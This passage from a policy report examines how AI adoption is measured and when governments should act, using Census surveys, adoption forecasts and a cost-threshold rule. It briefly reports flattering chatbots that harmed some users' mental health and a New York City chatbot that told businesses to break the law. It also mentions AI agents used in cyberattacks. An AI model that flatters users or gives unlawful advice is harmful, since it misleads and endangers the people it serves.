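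Highfill and Samuels also examined whether firms got what they wanted from AI by comparing early adopters' reasons for using it with later changes in each industry. The reasons came from a 2019 Census survey that covered AI use between 2016 and 2018. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where firms had wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to growth did not decline significantly, but firms used more capital and bought fewer services from other companies.

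AI use was also associated with more intensive research and development. Highfill and Samuels interpret this as a possible sign of larger changes to come, which would fit the J-curve. But industries that planned new products in 2018 may have been innovative ones that would have grown faster anyway, and the AI they used was very different from today's. Highfill and Samuels consider the links between reasons for using AI and results unclear, and the data too coarse to settle them.

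Expected AI use can predict adoption about six months ahead, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts changes in productivity or employment.

### The measures compared

In the table, "supported" means that sources from more than one setting show the measure and the outcome moving together. It does not mean that AI is the proven cause. "Mixed" covers results that conflict, weaken under reasonable checks or show no clear link. "Untested" means good evidence is missing. Integration is untested, although the theory of complementary investment suggests it should predict productivity best. The Census Bureau first asked its broadest questions about training and new workflows at the end of 2025, so the answers can't yet be compared with several years of later growth.

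| Measure | Productivity | Employment | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who use AI | Supported | Mixed | Mixed |
| Share of firms that use AI | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Hours saved | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| Exposure scores | Untested | Mixed | Mixed |
| Expected use | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Firms' reasons for adopting AI | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Integration into regular work | Untested | Untested | Untested |
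| Token counts | Untested | Untested | Untested |

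## Using diffusion measures to decide when policy should act

No measure of diffusion has yet reliably predicted changes in employment, but governments still have to decide when to prepare for them. Waiting gives governments better evidence but less time to act on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that there is time, because they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

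### The slow-diffusion argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and the changes to organisations, laws and habits that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit. A better model has little effect until somebody builds a useful product with it, and the product has large economic effects only after many organisations have changed how they work.

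Their evidence is strongest for high-stakes decisions. They listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of mistreatment. Most of these systems use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex ones can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew.

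Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so governments and organisations have many chances to shape them. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and to treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right.

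A government can justify waiting for clear evidence only if large effects from AI require wide use, wide use requires organisations to change, and that change is slow and visible enough to give warning.

### Harm from a small number of users

AI can have some large effects even when very few people use it. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, with software of a kind that security testers had built to probe their clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

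An adoption rate would not show any of this. If 5,000 people in Britain used AI to attack computer systems, they would be less than 0.01 percent of its adults, and few would admit it in a survey.

Tests of what models can do and reports of incidents are much better guides to this risk. Capability tests can come before the harm but don't show whether anyone will use the capability, and incident reports show harm only after it has happened. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November officials were pointing to a surge in the software flaws that suppliers were finding, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported more attacks three weeks later, so a government that had waited for incidents would have missed the warning that the flaws provided.

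Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is their answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. They reply that their argument about misuse rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, and that it never rested on slow diffusion.

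Their main precedent is earlier security software. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders also used these tools, had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems, and made the tools a standard part of defence. The NCSC's findings partly support this view, since the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

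But good practice also has to spread, so slow diffusion may make this risk worse. If organisations such as hospitals and schools are slow to change, they will be slow to fix their systems, while attackers face no such delay. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Central fixes avoid part of the problem, because each one protects everyone who installs the update. Developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

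AI companies' use of unreleased models in their own research can also have large effects with few users. A company with 5,000 employees could rely on such a model for most of its research without measurably changing any national adoption rate, and its customers would not need to change anything. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the slow-diffusion argument with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on repeated exchange between research and real-world use.

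They doubt that AI systems which improve themselves could escape this dependence, because many obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the systems. Drug trials and experiments on economic policy take time however clever the researcher is. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Faster research could also shorten the wait for each new product, even if customers adopted each one as slowly as before. To track this risk, a government would need to know how capable the internal models are, how much research they do, and what goes wrong when they do it.

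### Effects that need no reorganisation

Many people can also use AI without their organisations changing. In the Census Bureau's survey, most firms that used AI had changed nothing in their business to accommodate it. More than half of American adults use generative AI outside work. Such use is enough to cause some social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users' mental health, both of which surprised most observers.

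Counting the people who have access to an AI tool can greatly overstate how much they use it. For nearly a year, OpenAI offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 came with an automatic switch that chose the model for the user, which shows how quickly habits can change when users have nothing to learn.

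Firms may also cut hiring before they reorganise, because a manager who expects AI to do junior staff's work can leave vacancies unfilled. If the manager is wrong, the firm can hire later, but the people it turned away will have missed months or years of experience.

The argument for patience is therefore strongest for national productivity, where reorganisation matters most, and weak for effects that a single person, manager or research laboratory can produce. A legal review in Jotwell adds that the argument doesn't apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

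### How much warning surveys give

The Census Bureau publishes results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) unusually quickly. On 22 October 2026, it released businesses' answers about the two weeks to 4 October. But a forecast based on these figures depends heavily on a number that nobody can observe.

According to Kent Applied, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Both figures are from before the survey began using the term "Super Intelligence". If adoption follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling K, then ln(s / (K − s)), where s is the adoption rate, rises by a constant amount r each year, which is the curve's speed.

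If every firm will eventually use AI, K is 100. The quantity rose from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so r is about 0.50 per year. At that rate it reaches zero, when half of all firms use AI, after another 1.12 / 0.50 = 2.2 years, or around the end of 2028. If only half of firms will ever use AI, K is 50. The quantity rose from −0.64 to −0.03 over the same period, so r is about 0.69 per year, and in October 2026 adoption was within weeks of its fastest growth. After that peak, growth would slow as adoption approached 50 percent.

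| Date | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% | BTOS rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| May 2026 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 19.8 |
| October 2026 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| October 2027 | 35.1 | 32.9 | |
| October 2028 | 47.2 | 39.6 | |
| October 2030 | 71.0 | 46.9 | |

The May rate comes from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Both curves are about a percentage point too high for that month, because growth was slower in the spring and faster afterwards. They differ by less than 0.2 points, well within the survey's margin of error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. Even in October 2027 they will be only about two points apart, and an error as large as May's could hide half of that gap.

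Sampling error matters less than the assumed ceiling on adoption. If both survey figures were off by half a point in opposite directions, the projected date when half of firms use AI would move by at most about five months. The choice of period matters more than sampling error. An official who fitted the curve with a 100 percent ceiling in May 2026 would have put that date around the beginning of 2030, and five more months of data brought it forward by about a year.

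Changing the measure has a similar effect. If firms using AI accounted for slightly over 40 percent of jobs in October 2026, and that share grows at the same speed, it will pass 50 percent around the middle of 2027. In 2025, Epoch AI adjusted Ramp's payment data for industry, fitted an S-curve to it, and projected that about 80 percent of businesses would use AI by 2028, though it remained wary of the data.

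Passing a law takes longer than resolving any of these uncertainties would. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act came into force in August 2024, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. At that pace, a law proposed in January 2027 would come into force in April 2030. By then, about two thirds of American firms would be using AI if adoption followed the curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, and 46 percent if it followed the other. A government that waited until late 2027 to see which curve was right would delay its law by most of another year.

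Spending can start sooner. The US Congress created emergency unemployment benefits within weeks in March 2020, though outdated state computer systems then delayed many payments. But Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about American lawmaking, which they blame on decades of added procedures and opportunities to veto. They noted in a 2026 essay that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures with support from both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency and auditing.

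Governments measure organisational change much less often than adoption, even though it is the slow step that is supposed to give warning. The Census Bureau released firms' detailed answers about new workflows and training on 7 May, three months after it finished collecting them. It has asked firms only twice how AI affected their employment, as Tabarrok points out, and a company could redesign a whole department between two such surveys.

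### Matching decisions to measures

A government should require more evidence for a decision that would be costly if it turned out to be unnecessary. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning action against a problem that never comes, and M the extra cost of a missed signal, meaning a failure to act on a problem that does come. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the problem is greater than

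F / (F + M)

If preparing for job losses would waste $1 billion when none occur, and failing to prepare would cost $4 billion when they do, preparing is worthwhile once the probability of job losses exceeds 20 percent. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 80 percent. Officials can rarely put exact figures on either cost, but they often know which is larger.

| Decision | Measure that should prompt it | More costly mistake |
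|---|---|---|
| Unemployment support | Unemployment, and hiring by age and occupation | Missed signal |
| Retraining | Tasks that AI takes over, by industry | False alarm, if the training is narrow |
| Access for poorer regions | Share of people online, and AI use among them | Missed signal |
| Opening a competition inquiry | Share of customers that depend on one supplier | Missed signal |
| Breaking up a company | Proven harm to customers or rivals | False alarm |
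| Public-sector capacity | Backlogs, error rates and demand from the public | Missed signal |
| Testing and incident reporting | Capability tests and early incidents | Missed signal |
| Bans on releasing models | Evidence of severe harm that other measures can't prevent | Disputed |

The share of firms using AI should not trigger unemployment support, because nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on jobs even though 69 percent of their firms used AI. Payroll data measure employment more directly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced a dashboard that uses ADP's payroll records to track the employment gap for young workers each month, though the sample doesn't represent the whole economy.

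Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. The Stanford lab cites an American study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. It also cites a Danish study that found a similar age pattern but no relation to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Unemployment support doesn't have to wait for the answer, since people who lose work to a recession need income as much as people who lose it to AI. The simplest trigger for that support is a rise in unemployment. America's Extended Benefits programme automatically adds weeks of payments when a state's unemployment passes a set level and stops them when unemployment falls, so a false alarm costs some months of payments.

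*Retraining* is harder to reverse and needs an earlier signal, because a course takes time to design and complete. The best available signal is probably the share of firms in an industry that report AI taking over employees' tasks. Firms' plans to use AI can support it, since nationally they have recently matched later use to within about a percentage point. If a government trains thousands of people for one occupation, AI may soon change that occupation too. Broader training in using and checking AI is safer when the evidence is weak.

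In poorer regions, the overall adoption rate doesn't show what kind of help people need. Suppose 20 percent of people use AI in each of two regions. In one, 40 percent are online and half of them use AI. In the other, 95 percent are online and about a fifth of them do. The first region needs internet connections, and the second may need training, lower prices or tools in the local language. Little of the money spent on connections is wasted if AI proves less useful than expected, because connections have other uses, but money spent on training is wasted if the tool doesn't work in the local language.

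Competition authorities need to know how many customers depend on one supplier, which neither adoption rates nor simple market shares measure. If 80 percent of firms pay one AI company but half of those also pay a rival, only 40 percent of firms depend on it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration is a safety concern, because a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it. An inquiry takes few resources to open and can end without action, but breaking up a company is very hard to undo, and the market may have changed on its own by the time the case ends.

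Public bodies may need more staff and better systems even if they don't use AI themselves. If residents use chatbots to write twice as many objections to planning applications, the council has twice as many to read. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because the rules are so complex, and that governments lag far behind in offering such guidance. They also warn against haste, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. A growing backlog is therefore a reason to hire technical staff and run tests, but public bodies should use measured error rates to decide whether to put a system into general use.

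People disagree most about *safety rules*. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a rule addresses harms that have not yet happened, restricts companies that are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also argue that restricting AI models would gain a few months at most, because open models are close behind the leading ones.

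A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix known flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that tests before release could provide that time. More seriously, some possible harms, such as a deliberate pandemic, can't be undone. For those, M is so large that a low probability could justify action, and acting after the first incident would be too late. The formula doesn't settle the dispute over bans, which is mostly about the probability and whether a ban would work. It does support cheap precautions on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several of these, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

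*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, warns that delay is also risky and favours building government capacity before the evidence is settled. This is good advice when the preparation would be useful in many futures. For example, inspectors who understand AI will be useful whether it spreads in five years or thirty.

### Proposals for better data

One proposal is to make employers report the jobs they cut, create or leave unfilled because of AI. US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill on such reporting in November 2025. New York State already asks employers who file mass layoff notices whether automation played a part.

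Businesses would bear the cost of the paperwork, but exempting small firms would keep it down, because fewer than 1 percent of American firms have more than half of the jobs. A harder problem is that employers may not know the answer or may prefer not to give it. A company with falling sales can blame AI to look modern, and one that fears bad publicity can blame the economy. There is also no record of a vacancy that a manager never advertised.

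Statistical agencies could link firms' answers about AI use to payroll and tax records instead of asking employers what caused changes in hiring. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms that adopted AI with hiring at similar firms that did not. Linking the records poses a serious privacy risk because a record that combines pay, employer and job title can identify a person even without a name. Limiting access to approved researchers and banning the publication of results for very small groups would reduce the risk but not remove it. Firms might also answer fewer surveys if they thought regulators could see their replies.

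A second source is data that companies already hold. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* compared Ramp's own rate of 46.6 percent with the Bureau's much lower one and attributed the difference to the old survey question. But the new wording raised the Census rate by only about seven points, a fifth of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because Ramp's customers differ from typical businesses. Company data are detailed and available quickly, but they need to be used alongside a representative survey that shows whom they leave out.

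AI developers could publish more usage data, such as token counts by industry, with agents' work counted separately from chats. They can reasonably object that conversations contain customers' secrets and that detailed sales figures would help competitors. Publishing only totals for broad industries, checked by an independent auditor, would largely address both concerns. These totals would still exclude people who run open models on their own computers, as some attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the use of proprietary models may be easier to monitor, though they also see open models as valuable for research on risks.

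Stable survey questions would cost the least and raise few privacy concerns. The Census Bureau has changed its main AI question twice in a year. The second change, which Willison describes, replaced both the name of the technology and the examples. A question that never changed would eventually become outdated, so the Bureau needs a way to introduce new wording without losing the old series.

The Bureau could give each version to half of a panel. With about 10,000 answers to each, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about one percentage point. Repeating the test across all six panels would reduce that margin to about 0.4 points in twelve weeks, enough to measure a break like the one in November 2025 precisely. The Bureau could also move two questions from its occasional supplement into the regular survey: whether AI has taken over employees' tasks, and whether the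 firm has built new workflows around it. Only about one in ten businesses now replies, and a longer form could reduce that further, so the Bureau may have to drop other questions to make room.
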